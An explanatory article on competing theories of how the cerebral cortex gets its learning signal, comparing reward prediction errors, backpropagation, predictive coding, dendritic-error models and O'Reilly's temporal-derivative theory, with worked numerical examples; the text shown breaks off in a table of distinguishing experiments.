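# The cortex's learning signal: theories, evidence, and its relevance to AI alignment and psychiatry

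## What a learning signal is

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Much of what a person learns, from recognizing faces to speaking a language, depends on plasticity there, meaning lasting changes in the strength of the connections (synapses) between neurons. A learning signal is any signal that guides how a network's connections change. Artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by adjustable connections called weights, also need one. Before training starts, an engineer writes down the quantity that training should reduce or increase, but nobody can yet write down such a quantity for the cortex.

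Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the research organization Convergent Research, described some possibilities for what the cortex is doing in an interview with Patel (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). It might be predicting its next input, classifying images, or filling in any missing part of its input from any other part. He said "no one knows" which of these it is doing.

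### Objective, signal and source

Phrases such as "the brain's reward signal" and "the brain's cost function" conflate three things that can vary separately. The first is the objective function, the quantity that learning reduces or increases (called a "loss" or "cost" when learning reduces it). The second is the learning signal, which physically arrives at a synapse and changes it. The third is whatever determines what counts as good, which is an engineer in the artificial case and presumably some mixture of genes, inborn circuits and earlier learning in an animal. Marblestone's essay in the magazine Asterisk groups loss functions, cost functions and reward together as training signals. That is fine in an overview, but it causes problems when researchers need to decide what to measure.

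Song learning in birds, which the same essay describes, illustrates the difference between the objective, the learning signal and the source. A young songbird memorizes the song of an older tutor and then practises thousands of times. The objective is the match between its own song and the memory. The learning signal is the firing of certain dopamine neurons, which changes when a note comes closer to the tutor's version or moves further from it. The source is the bird's inborn tendency to copy its elders, along with whatever circuit suppresses the correction when the bird sings to a mate. A biologist could record those dopamine neurons perfectly without learning where the tendency to copy comes from.

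Knowing the objective does not determine the learning signal either. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) points out that a cost function alone does not predict how the brain reaches its minimum. Theorists usually add the assumption of gradient descent, in which all the synapses change a little in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. But which direction is fastest depends on how one measures the size of a change. A theorist who measures a synapse's change in absolute units will derive a different steepest direction from the same cost than one who measures it as a percentage of the synapse's current strength.

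Inference in the other direction, from plasticity back to the objective, is no safer. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, write down the least that a plasticity rule must do to count as reducing a cost. If L is the cost, W the synaptic strengths and ΔW the small change that the rule makes, then

(dL/dW) · ΔW < 0,

so the change must point at least partly downhill. Many different rules pass that test for a given cost, and a given rule can pass it for many costs. Bredenberg and Savin add that when some setting of the synapses minimizes one objective, infinitely many other objectives have their minimum at the same setting.

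### How engineers train a transformer

Most current large language models use a network design called the transformer. Their training usually has two stages, which differ in the feedback the network gets after each attempt.

In the first stage, the network reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every position gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text itself provides the right answer, which is the token that actually comes next. If the network gave that token probability p, the loss at that position is −log p. The loss is 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when p is 0.9, 1.39 when p is 0.25, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over enormous amounts of text.

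Suppose the vocabulary had only four words, and after "the cat sat on the" the network gave probabilities of 0.25 to "mat", 0.50 to "sofa", 0.20 to "roof" and 0.05 to "moon". If the next word is "mat", the loss is a single number, 1.39. But because the training program has both the right word and the formula for the loss, it can also calculate the rate at which the loss would change if each of the four raw output scores rose slightly. For a wrong word, this rate equals the word's probability, and for the right word it equals the probability minus one. The results are −0.75 for "mat", 0.50 for "sofa", 0.20 for "roof" and 0.05 for "moon", so the program should raise the score for "mat" and lower the others, "sofa" most of all. *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector* (Clark, Abbott and Chung, 2021) calls this list of numbers the output error vector. Backpropagation, the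 algorithm that computes how changing each connection would change the objective, starts from this vector and works back through the layers to calculate a correction for every weight. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more, and there is a new vector at every position in the text.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The network writes a whole answer, and a scorer returns a reward, a number that rates the answer but doesn't indicate what would have been better. The scorer may be another network that imitates human ratings, or a program that checks a calculation. Suppose a 500-token answer gets a reward of 0.8, and the network's answers to that question average 0.5. In the simplest method, training pushes up the probability of all 500 tokens, including any mistakes, with the same weight of 0.3, the difference between the two. It takes many answers for training to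 favor the tokens that regularly lead to high reward over the rest.

The loss and the reward are both single numbers, but the program can differentiate only the loss with respect to each output. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) point out in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that when the cost comes from an unknown environment, the learner has to try things and see what happens. Even in the second stage, though, backpropagation still runs inside the transformer, computing how each weight affected the probabilities of the tokens the network wrote. Without it, the single reward could not be turned into separate corrections for billions of weights, and an animal that receives a reward needs some mechanism that does the same job.

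### One number or many

Credit assignment means working out which connections contributed to an error and how each should change. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, illustrates it with a chess player who wants to know which moves lost the game. An animal faces several such problems at once. *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021) distinguishes between working out which cue led to the reward, which context mattered, and which past action deserves the credit.

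With a single number to go on, a network can learn by jiggling. Marblestone and colleagues describe the crudest version, in which one weight changes slightly, the network runs again, and the change stays if the cost fell. It works, one weight at a time, and is far too slow. Jiggling all the weights together saves no time overall, because the effect of each weight disappears among the effects of the others. Jiggling neurons does better, since a network has far fewer neurons than synapses. Lansdell, Prakash and Kording (2019), in *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem*, write the resulting estimate of how a neuron's activity affects the cost as

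(cost with noise − cost without noise) × (the neuron's own noise) ÷ (the noise scale).

When a network learns from random perturbations of its neurons, each neuron needs only its own noise and one number common to the whole network, which a widely released chemical could plausibly carry. The resulting estimate of the gradient points in the right direction on average, but its variance grows with the number of neurons. Backpropagation's estimate for a single example has no variance, however large the network. The growing variance would slow learning, which is the main reason to doubt that a reward signal alone could train a cortex with billions of neurons.

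Reward and detailed feedback can also work together. Lansdell and colleagues used the noisy single-number method to train only a network's feedback pathway, which then delivered specific corrections to each neuron. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their network reached 74.8% accuracy, against 76.9% with backpropagation and 72.4% with fixed random feedback. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 48.1%, 51.2% and 47.3%, in the same order. The gain over random feedback is small and the networks were modest, so the result is best read as a proof of concept.

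Clark and colleagues tested an intermediate case in which every unit receives the same signal, the full output error vector. This normally fails because a unit can raise one output and lower another, so whether its activity should rise or fall depends on the weights of later connections. They removed the ambiguity by forbidding negative weights beyond the first layer and by making each unit a small vector with one component per output. Learning then matched backpropagation in the same networks. The ban on negative weights has some biological support, since the cortical neurons that project to other areas are excitatory, but Clark and colleagues describe the vector-valued units as speculative. The experiment still shows that how many numbers a signal contains is separate from whether different neurons receive different signals, two properties that "scalar versus vector" tends to merge.

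### Reward prediction error

Reinforcement learning rarely uses raw reward as its learning signal. It compares the reward with what the learner expected. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the standard formula, which in plain notation is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward received on this step, V is the learner's estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later reward. The reward prediction error δ is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the previous one. A positive δ means things went better than expected.

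In a hypothetical experiment, an animal sees a light and, one step later, gets a drop of juice worth 1. The light comes at unpredictable moments, so the value of the situation before it stays at 0. We set γ to 1 to keep the sums simple. V(light) starts at 0 and changes after each trial by half the error at the time of the juice. On the fifth trial, the experimenter withholds the juice.

| Trial | V(light) at start | δ when the light appears | δ when juice is due | V(light) afterwards |
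|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | +0.88 | +0.12 | 0.94 |
| 5 (no juice) | 0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 0.47 |

On trial 2, for instance, the error is 0 + 0.50 − 0 = 0.50 when the light appears and 1 + 0 − 0.50 = 0.50 when the juice arrives. Over the trials, the error moves from the juice to the light that predicts it. If the juice is omitted, the error is negative at the moment it should have come. Dopamine neurons are the usual candidates for carrying such a signal in the brain.

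In this example, the objective is the animal's future reward and the signal is δ. The source is whatever makes juice worth 1 to a thirsty animal, which the formula doesn't specify. δ carries little information. If the juice on trial 20 were orange instead of apple and the animal liked both equally, δ would be near zero. But a sensory prediction error, the difference between the input a network predicted and the input it received, would be large, and it would have many components, because taste, smell and colour could each differ from the prediction.

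### The parts of the brain involved

The cortex has six layers of tissue, numbered from the surface inwards. Marblestone notes in his conversation with Patel that the layers of an artificial network are more like a series of connected cortical areas than like these six layers. The main excitatory cells are pyramidal neurons. Each has short basal dendrites around the cell body and one long apical dendrite that extends towards the surface, where it receives much of the feedback from other areas. Theorists care about this shape because a neuron with two partly separate input zones could hold both its ordinary activity and an error at once, and backpropagation needs both. Researchers dispute whether the cortex runs anything like backpropagation.

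The thalamus, which lies below the cortex, relays signals from the senses and between cortical areas, and the cortex sends signals back to it. The striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, receives signals from the cortex and helps choose actions and learn from reward. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and much social and sexual behaviour. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of what the researcher Steven Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, which he proposes is the source of the brain's rewards.

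Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. Certain neurons release them widely, and they change how other neurons respond and learn. Marblestone and colleagues stress that neuromodulators can turn plasticity on and off in particular areas at particular times. A neuromodulator might be an error signal, or a switch that lets some other error signal take effect. A rise in its concentration during learning is consistent with both.

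### Objectives in the plural

The 2016 paper by Marblestone, Wayne and Kording set out three hypotheses that still frame much of the discussion:

1. The brain optimizes cost functions. Neurons in an area change their properties so as to get better at whatever the cost function defines as their role, and the brain has efficient means of credit assignment through many layers.
2. The cost functions are diverse. They differ between areas (error in a movement here, surprise at an image there) and change over development.
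3. Optimization takes place within a structure built in advance, with specialized systems for problems such as memory storage, routing of information and the choice of actions.

The second hypothesis offers an explanation of where the brain's targets come from, since infants get few labelled examples. The paper proposed that the brain generates a sequence of costs internally. A crude inborn detector, responding to something like two dots above a line, could first train an area to find faces. Signals related to social reward could later train the same area to tell expressions apart. The evidence for the first hypothesis was thinner. The paper showed that several mechanisms of credit assignment are compatible with known neural circuitry, and it cited movements that come close to minimizing energy or risk. But compatibility is a weak test of whether the brain uses such a mechanism, and evolution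 could have wired in efficient movement without much optimization during a lifetime.

In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues proposed a research programme based on a similar outlook. Designers of artificial networks specify objective functions, learning rules and architectures, and training determines the rest. The paper argues that neuroscientists should look for the same three components in brains. *Beyond the reducing valve* later added training data as a fourth. The original list understandably omits the source of the objective, because in machine learning the designer supplies it, but for a brain that source needs its own explanation.

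All this assumes that there are objectives to find, but a system can learn without optimizing any single function. Bredenberg and Savin give the example of the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which connections strengthen between units that are active together. After learning, a fragment of a stored pattern makes the network settle into the whole pattern. The learning is useful because it creates these stable states, not because it directly minimizes an objective. They also consider that the brain may be made of interacting systems whose goals only partly overlap, so that progress in one could damage another. They still prefer a unified objective wherever one will do, because it is simpler.

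A common reply is that one can nearly always find some function that a learning process reduces. For instance, some rules that strengthen connections between co-active neurons minimize the error in reconstructing the input from a few components. But Bredenberg and Savin note that one could always declare the brain's objective to be behaving exactly as it does, and the theory would then predict nothing. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) makes a useful distinction between a system that explicitly minimizes a cost function and one whose dynamics an observer can merely describe that way. In a system that does so explicitly, some part computes the error, and interfering with that part should redirect what the system learns.

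Gershman, by contrast, keeps the idea of an objective, because he thinks improvement on an objective is what distinguishes learning from other changes, such as wear and tear. But he suspects that the search for a single objective is misguided, because people make up new goals as they go. A reward maximizer that could stay at the rewarded end of a maze would stay there, whereas a person who has solved the maze loses interest and looks for something else to do. He proposes that agents choose goals for the positive prediction errors they expect along the way, which vanish once the agent has learned how to reach the goal. On that account, no fixed goal would describe what a person is learning to do, and researchers would need to look instead for a stable rule by which one goal replaces another.

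## Theories in which the cortex learns by predicting its input

Many researchers treat prediction as the leading candidate for the cortex's objective, mainly because it doesn't require anyone to label the input. The senses deliver new input all day, and each moment of it provides the right answer to a prediction made just before. For example, a child who watches a ball roll behind a sofa can guess where it will come out, and a second later sees where it does.

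A network could predict the next image quite well, though, while learning only how images tend to change. In *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues tested whether prediction can also teach categories. They built a large simulation of the visual system and trained it only to predict what came next in short movies of objects turning and moving. Its higher areas came to group the objects by shape, and the groups matched people's judgments of how similar the objects were. Comparison networks that learned to predict by ordinary backpropagation formed no categories beyond the resemblances already present in the images. So prediction can produce abstract categories but doesn't guarantee them, and the network's structure seems to matter too.

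O'Reilly and colleagues use the word "prediction" only for anticipating future input. Many other theorists also use it when higher areas reconstruct the current input. These are different objectives, because a network could become excellent at reconstructing its current input and still fail to anticipate what comes next.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

Next-token prediction also takes its correct answers from the data. Ohmae and Ohmae (2025) argue in *The brain-AI convergence* that the cortex and the transformer both build an internal model of the world by learning from prediction errors, and that both reuse this model to understand input and generate output. They make the same claim about the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a much simpler circuit. If they are right, the learning objective alone can't explain why the cortex does things the cerebellum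 doesn't.

The comparison is weaker for the form of the input. A language model can give every possible continuation a probability because it chooses from a fixed list of tokens, but there is no such list of possible next images. A cortex might instead reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual firing, but then it would predict a blur in the middle when a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right. Or it might predict an abstract description of the coming scene, which would teach it something different. Vision, unlike text, also doesn't arrive in discrete steps, so a theory of cortical prediction has to specify how far ahead the cortex predicts and when it checks the prediction against the input.

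Ohmae and Ohmae point out that a transformer takes in a whole passage at once, while a listener hears one word at a time and has to remember the earlier ones. A transformer's error also arises only at the output. In the theory of cortex they favour, errors arise at every level, and higher areas predict more abstract things, such as what kind of meaning comes next. They cite brain recordings that fit such a hierarchy better than they fit next-word prediction alone.

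An animal's actions also change its input, whereas a language model training on existing text has no effect on which token comes next. When an animal turns its head, its whole visual input shifts, and it has to predict the consequences of its own movements. It could easily reduce its prediction error by staying somewhere dark and quiet where nothing happens. Since animals go out and look for food instead, a theory based on prediction also has to explain what they want.

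Finally, engineers usually train a language model first and hold its weights fixed while people use it. The cortex learns during use, from one experience at a time. Each synapse can change based only on the two neurons it joins and whatever chemicals reach it, a restriction that has shaped most of the theories below.

### Why one broadcast number is not enough

The simplest way to satisfy the restriction would be to broadcast the total prediction error as a single number and let each neuron learn from its own random variations, as in the perturbation method described earlier. But that method gets noisier as the network grows.

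Suppose N neurons each vary by a random amount ξ, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that g is the true effect of a neuron's activity on the cost. The cost then changes by

g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + g_Nξ_N.

Neuron 1 multiplies this number by its own ξ₁. Over many attempts the product averages g₁, which is what the neuron needs, because the other terms average zero. On a single attempt the other terms don't cancel. If every neuron has an effect of the same size g, they add noise of about √N × g, which is ten times the signal with 100 neurons and a thousand times the signal with a million. It takes roughly N attempts to average the noise down to the size of the signal. At one attempt per second, a single rough estimate of which way to change takes 12 days for a million neurons and 32 years for a billion. The calculation is pessimistic for tasks in which only a few neurons affect the outcome,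 since the others then add no noise.

*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reports that models with only a global error signal learn slowly and fail to scale with network size. Similarly, *The brain as a blueprint* says that a global dopamine signal is unlikely to be the main driver of credit assignment.

A chemical error signal can be useful without being precise. In *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026) simulated spiking neurons on a grid with only 10% of the possible feedback connections, so most neurons received no error signal directly. They then let the signal leak from each neuron to its eight neighbours, as a chemical would. The networks learned all three test tasks better with the leak than without it, though still less well than with backpropagation. But the leaked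 signals started out as specific errors, so this scheme still needs a way to compute those errors.

### The objections to backpropagation in the brain

Backpropagation gives every neuron its own correction, which is why theorists want the cortex to have something close to it. A chain of three units shows what that would require. An input unit connects to a hidden unit with a weight of 0.6, and the hidden unit connects to a prediction unit with a weight of 0.5. If the input is 1, the hidden unit's activity is 0.6 and the prediction is 0.3. If the actual outcome is 1, the error at the prediction unit is 0.7. The hidden unit's error is 0.7 times the weight of its connection to the prediction unit, or 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Each weight then changes in proportion to the sending unit's activity times the receiving unit's error, which is 1 × 0.35 = 0.35 for the first connection and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for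 the second.

The oldest objection is that a synapse doesn't have the information it needs unless some signal brings it there. The first synapse needs the 0.35, which depends on an error and a weight elsewhere in the network. In a deep network, that number depends on everything downstream.

A related objection, the weight transport problem, is that the error has to travel back through the same weight, 0.5, that carried the activity forward. Real synapses mostly work in one direction. Whittington and Bogacz note that pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than they would by chance, but by no means always, and the strengths of the two connections would still have to match.

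Backpropagation also alternates between computing the network's output, while storing all the activities, and running a separate calculation backwards with those activities frozen. The cortex has no obvious pause for the backward calculation. Finally, errors can be negative but firing rates can't, and because neurons send all-or-none spikes, it is unclear how to compute the derivatives that backpropagation uses.

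The weight transport problem has turned out to be the least damaging of these. *The brain as a blueprint* describes feedback alignment, in which errors travel back through fixed random weights. The forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful for training them. Another method, sign symmetry, uses backward weights that share only the sign of the forward ones. In some cases, its accuracy on ImageNet, a large and difficult set of photographs, approaches that of backpropagation. Getting an error to each synapse is harder, and the theories below differ mainly in where they put that error.

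### Predictive coding: errors in separate neurons

Rao and Ballard proposed the classic version of predictive coding in 1999. Each area of their model contains neurons that represent its current interpretation of the input and other neurons that signal errors. A higher area sends down a prediction of the activity in the area below it. The error neurons subtract the prediction from that activity and send up the difference. The higher area adjusts its interpretation until the difference is as small as possible, and then the synapses change so that the next prediction starts out closer. After training on photographs of natural scenes, the model represented features similar to those that neurons in visual cortex respond to.

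Whittington and Bogacz explain how such a circuit can approximate backpropagation, which the chain of three units illustrates. The hidden unit and the prediction unit are each paired with an error unit, which signals the difference between its partner's activity and what the previous level predicts for it. Before the outcome arrives, the activities are 0.6 and 0.3 and both errors are zero. The outcome then holds the prediction unit at 1. The hidden unit's own error pulls it back towards 0.6, while the prediction unit's error pushes it up, because a higher value would account better for the outcome. The hidden unit settles at 0.88, which leaves errors of 0.28 and 0.56. The hidden unit's error is 0.5 times the prediction unit's, as it would be in backpropagation, although backpropagation gives larger errors of 0.35 and 0.70.

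Each connection then changes in proportion to the activity of the sending unit times that of the error unit it reaches. This rule is Hebbian, which means it depends only on the joint activity of the two neurons at a synapse, so the locality objection does not apply. The circuit also needs no signal to start learning, because the error units stay inactive when nothing contradicts the prediction.

This scheme requires an elaborate circuit in which every representing neuron has its own error neuron. Whittington and Bogacz say there is no evidence for such one-to-one wiring in the neocortex. Signals also travel slowly, because they pass through an error neuron at each level. In a ten-layer network, a signal must cross 19 synapses in a row to produce a prediction, compared with nine in an ordinary network.

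In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) redesigned the circuit to address these problems. In their design, pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 carry errors, and those in layer 5 carry representations. Errors and representations travel between areas in separate streams, so predictions no longer pass through the error neurons. To test the design, they trained networks to imitate a randomly wired "teacher" network with the same number of areas, a task that requires learning in more than the last area. Their circuit matched networks trained by backpropagation at every depth they tried.

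Some of the original objections still apply to this version. The simulated error neurons can have negative output, which real neurons can't. The backward weights are noisy copies of the forward ones, whereas a complete model would have to learn them. The "loose" pairing between error and representation neurons is an exact pairing with random variation added. Max and colleagues acknowledge the negative outputs and suggest separate populations for positive and negative errors, but have not yet built these into the model.

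### Errors in apical dendrites and bursts

A pyramidal neuron could avoid the need for a partner if it kept its error in a different part of itself. Sacramento, Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm*, gave each model neuron a cell body, a basal compartment for input from below and an apical compartment for feedback from above. They added inhibitory interneurons, which are neurons that act within their own area, and connected them to the apical compartments. Learning then proceeds as follows:

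1. The interneurons learn to predict the feedback from the next area and to cancel it. As long as nothing unexpected happens, the apical dendrite is silent, even though the neuron itself is active.
2. An unexpected outcome changes the activity of the higher area, and so the feedback. The interneurons still cancel the feedback they expected, and the mismatch remains as a voltage in the apical dendrite.
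3. The voltage spreads to the cell body and raises or lowers the neuron's firing.
4. Each basal synapse changes in proportion to its input times the difference between the neuron's actual firing and the firing that the basal input alone would have produced.

In the three-unit chain, the interneuron would cancel the feedback expected from a prediction of 0.3, while the actual outcome was 1. With a backward weight of 0.5, this leaves 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35 in the apical dendrite, which is the error that backpropagation assigns to the hidden unit. In the actual model, the outcome only nudges the higher neurons, so the dendrite receives a scaled-down copy of this error. Sacramento and colleagues prove that the weight changes approach those of backpropagation as the feedback becomes very weak, if the backward and forward weights match. The model runs continuously, without separate phases.

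The model fits some of the known anatomy. Martinotti cells, a type of interneuron, receive input from pyramidal neurons in their own area and project to the apical dendrites of those neurons. But the model again relies on one-to-one wiring, because each interneuron also connects to one particular neuron in the area above so that it can learn what to cancel.

A dendrite's error signal could reach other neurons through bursts of spikes. Strong input to the apical dendrite can trigger a plateau potential, a long voltage change driven by calcium. This makes the neuron fire a rapid burst, which can trigger plasticity. In a 2021 model by Payeur and colleagues, the overall rate of firing events carries the ordinary signal from below, while the fraction of those events that are bursts carries the teaching signal from above. A neuron can then send both signals along the same axon, as long as the receiving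 circuits can tell them apart. A synapse strengthens when its neuron bursts more often than usual and weakens when it bursts less often.

A more serious doubt is whether dendritic errors can train deep networks. In the teacher-imitation task, Max and colleagues found that two models with dendritic errors, the Sacramento model and one other, learned poorly once errors had to cross more than two areas. They traced the other model's failure to imperfect cancellation. When the inhibition doesn't quite match the feedback, the remainder looks like an error, and each area passes it on to the next. They also question an earlier result, in which a three-area version of the Sacramento model learned to recognize handwritten digits, because a network without the first area can do equally well. Max and colleagues designed a competing theory, and a better cancellation mechanism might change the result.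 So far, nobody has shown that dendritic errors can train a deep hierarchy.

### Prospective configuration: activity changes before synapses

In the predictive coding example, the hidden unit moved from 0.6 to 0.88 before any weight changed. Researchers who wanted to approximate backpropagation had treated such shifts as a nuisance and kept them small. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that the shift makes learning efficient. Under their principle, called prospective configuration, the network first settles into the activity it should have had, given the outcome, and then the synapses change to make that activity more likely next time.

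The paper's example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. An ear injury then leaves it able to smell the salmon but not hear the water. Suppose the sight drives one hidden unit, which drives a sound unit and a smell unit, and that all weights and activities start at 1. Backpropagation weakens the connections from the sight to the hidden unit and from the hidden unit to the sound unit, because both contributed to the error. By the time the expected sound has fallen to about 0.65, the expected smell has fallen to 0.80, although the smell was there all along. Under prospective configuration, the hidden unit settles at 0.67 before the weights change. This activity would predict too little smell, and the resulting error at the smell unit strengthens the connection from the hidden unit to it. When the expected sound has fallen to 0.65, the expected smell is still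 0.93.

Song and colleagues compared prospective configuration with backpropagation in simulations, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Prospective configuration learned faster in a 15-layer image classifier, forgot less when two tasks alternated, and adapted better when the meaning of the outputs kept changing. It also did better when the weights changed after every example, which is how an animal has to learn. Backpropagation relies more on averaging over many examples at a time.

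They also reanalysed behavioural experiments. In one, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, on a single trial, the experimenters combined the red background with the push that had gone with blue. Afterwards people compensated differently on blue backgrounds, even though they hadn't seen blue on that trial. In a simple network trained by backpropagation, the unit for the blue context is inactive on such a trial, so its connections can't change. Under prospective configuration, the familiar push first activates the blue unit, and then its connections change.

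This is good evidence that people work out what situation they are in before they learn from it, but weaker evidence for this particular mechanism. More abstract statistical models had already explained the same behaviour, and the mechanism was compared with a network in which the outcome can't influence activity at all. The outcome also has to remain available while the network settles, and the predictive coding networks used in the simulations need matching forward and backward weights. Song and colleagues suggest that the weights would come to match if synapses gradually decayed, because learning changes the weights in both directions by the same amount.

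### The temporal-derivative theory: errors as a difference between two moments

Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, has developed a theory in which the same neurons represent first a prediction and then the outcome. The error is the change from one to the other, so the theory needs no error neurons or error compartment.

The theory gives a central role to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the visual areas of the cortex. The pulvinar receives many weaker connections from layer 6 of higher areas and a few very strong ones from layer 5 of lower areas. The layer 5 neurons fire in bursts. O'Reilly and colleagues propose that for about 75 milliseconds between bursts, the layer 6 input alone shapes the pulvinar's activity, which therefore represents a prediction. Then the layer 5 neurons burst and impose the actual outcome for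 about 25 milliseconds. The pulvinar sends its activity back to the cortex throughout, so cortical neurons also shift from reflecting the prediction to reflecting the outcome.

The learning rule, in its simplest form, is

Δw ∝ x⁻(y⁺ − y⁻),

where x⁻ is the activity of the sending neuron in the prediction phase, and y⁻ and y⁺ are the activities of the receiving neuron in the prediction and outcome phases. To see it at work, take the three-unit chain again and add a feedback connection of 0.5 from the prediction unit to the hidden unit. In the prediction phase the two units excite each other and settle at 0.8 and 0.4, since 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In the outcome phase the last unit goes to 1, which raises the hidden unit to 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1.

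| Unit | Prediction phase | Outcome phase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hidden | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Prediction | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The first connection should change in proportion to 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 and the second in proportion to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.63 and 0.548, and the network next predicts 0.48 instead of 0.40. The hidden unit's difference, 0.3, is the error above it times the feedback weight, which is what backpropagation would have computed. If the feedback weight had been −0.5, the hidden unit's activity would have dropped when the outcome arrived, and the first connection would have weakened when it should have strengthened. So this theory, too, requires forward and backward connections that roughly agree. Pyramidal neurons excite their targets, which should help the signs match.

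Whittington and Bogacz raise a different difficulty for theories of this type. Synapses need a signal that indicates the current phase, because the prediction and outcome phases push the weights in opposite directions. O'Reilly and colleagues answer that the layer 5 burst marks the outcome and triggers plasticity. Whittington and Bogacz agree that the problem is mild in sensory prediction, where the next input always arrives.

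The anatomical assumptions are more controversial. Most specialists think the layer 6 input to the pulvinar is modulatory, meaning that it adjusts the neurons' responses without driving them, but the theory only works if it drives them. O'Reilly and colleagues defend the theory by citing recordings from awake animals in which pulvinar neurons fire continuously, which they wouldn't do if only the occasional bursts drove them.

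### Is only one of these theories viable?

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) sets three criteria for a theory of cortical learning. The theory must approximate a general-purpose learning algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence. Known circuits of the cortex and connected structures must be able to carry it out. And there must be a detailed account of how it works in the chemistry of the synapse. O'Reilly concludes that only the temporal-derivative theory meets all three, a conclusion he calls "deliberately provocative".

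O'Reilly thinks only backpropagation meets the first criterion, since it trains essentially every powerful artificial network. He also uses the criterion to dismiss purely Hebbian learning, which extracts patterns of joint activity but has no known way to train a deep network towards a goal. That is a strong argument against Hebbian learning as a complete theory, but not against Hebbian synapses, because in predictive coding a Hebbian rule does the same job as backpropagation once one of the two neurons carries an error. Defenders of predictive coding and of dendritic errors can also say that their circuits approximate backpropagation just as well. Each approximation has to be shown to work in deep networks, as the failures of the dendritic models demonstrate, and O'Reilly and colleagues themselves wrote that their model needed too much computation to compete with much larger backpropagation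 networks. Song and colleagues would reject the criterion as stated, because they think that brains learn better from limited experience than backpropagation does.

The dispute over circuits is harder to settle. O'Reilly objects that predictive coding needs separate channels for predictions, outcomes and errors, which he finds implausible in a cortex where everything connects to everything else. He adds that in the standard version only errors travel upwards, although higher areas clearly hold positive representations of the stimulus. Defenders can easily answer the second objection, because higher areas in predictive coding also contain neurons that represent the stimulus, and the errors update them. In response to the first, Max and colleagues propose that the cortical layers separate the signals, and they cite many reports of neurons in layers 2 and 3 that respond when input violates expectation.

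Those responses could also result from adaptation, in which neurons that have been active for a while respond less. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that an expected stimulus keeps the same neurons active, whereas a surprising one recruits fresh ones, so surprise would raise activity even in a cortex without error neurons. Omitting an expected stimulus is a better test, because there is no new input to recruit fresh neurons, yet neurons that signal less input than predicted should fire. Experimenters would still have to make sure that the firing didn't reflect the prediction itself.

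O'Reilly has the most explicit proposal about synaptic chemistry. Two enzymes, CaMKII and DAPK1, compete to strengthen or weaken a synapse, and calcium entering the neuron activates both. If CaMKII responded quickly and DAPK1 slowly, their competition would compare recent activity with slightly earlier activity, as the theory requires, but these relative speeds are still an assumption. Jang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes O'Reilly, report synaptic changes with the predicted signs, but this result reflects the outcome of the competition and does not establish the enzymes' speeds.

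O'Reilly describes a fast form of plasticity, found in the hippocampus (a structure important for memory) and in layer 5 of the cortex, in which plateau potentials in the distal dendrites cause synapses to change. He regards it as a supplement that tunes output neurons. A defender of the rival dendritic theories could equally see it as the mechanism those theories need, although what drives it in the cortex is still unclear. The cycle in O'Reilly's own theory has lengthened from about 100 milliseconds in 2020 to roughly 200 milliseconds in 2026, with an outcome phase that starts about 100 milliseconds after the prediction phase. He presents the variation as a range of natural rhythms, but flexible timing makes the theory harder to refute.

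The claim that the temporal-derivative theory is the only viable one is therefore too strong. The first criterion doesn't separate it from its main rivals, the second is in dispute, and the account that would satisfy the third is partly conjecture. O'Reilly calls for more experiments to decide between the alternatives. Several mechanisms may also coexist. Whittington and Bogacz suggest that the models may describe different parts of a more complicated network. Temporal differences would suit sensory prediction, where the outcome always arrives, and explicit errors would suit tasks where the timing of the outcome is uncertain.

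### Measurements that would separate the theories

Each theory puts the error in a different place, so each predicts at least one result that the others don't. Max and colleagues propose the noise experiment in the first row, and the other predictions follow from the mechanisms described above.

| Theory | Where the error is | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding with error neurons | Firing of separate neurons, probably in layers 2 and 3 | Noise added to layers 2 and 3 disrupts learning far more than the same noise added to layer 5 |
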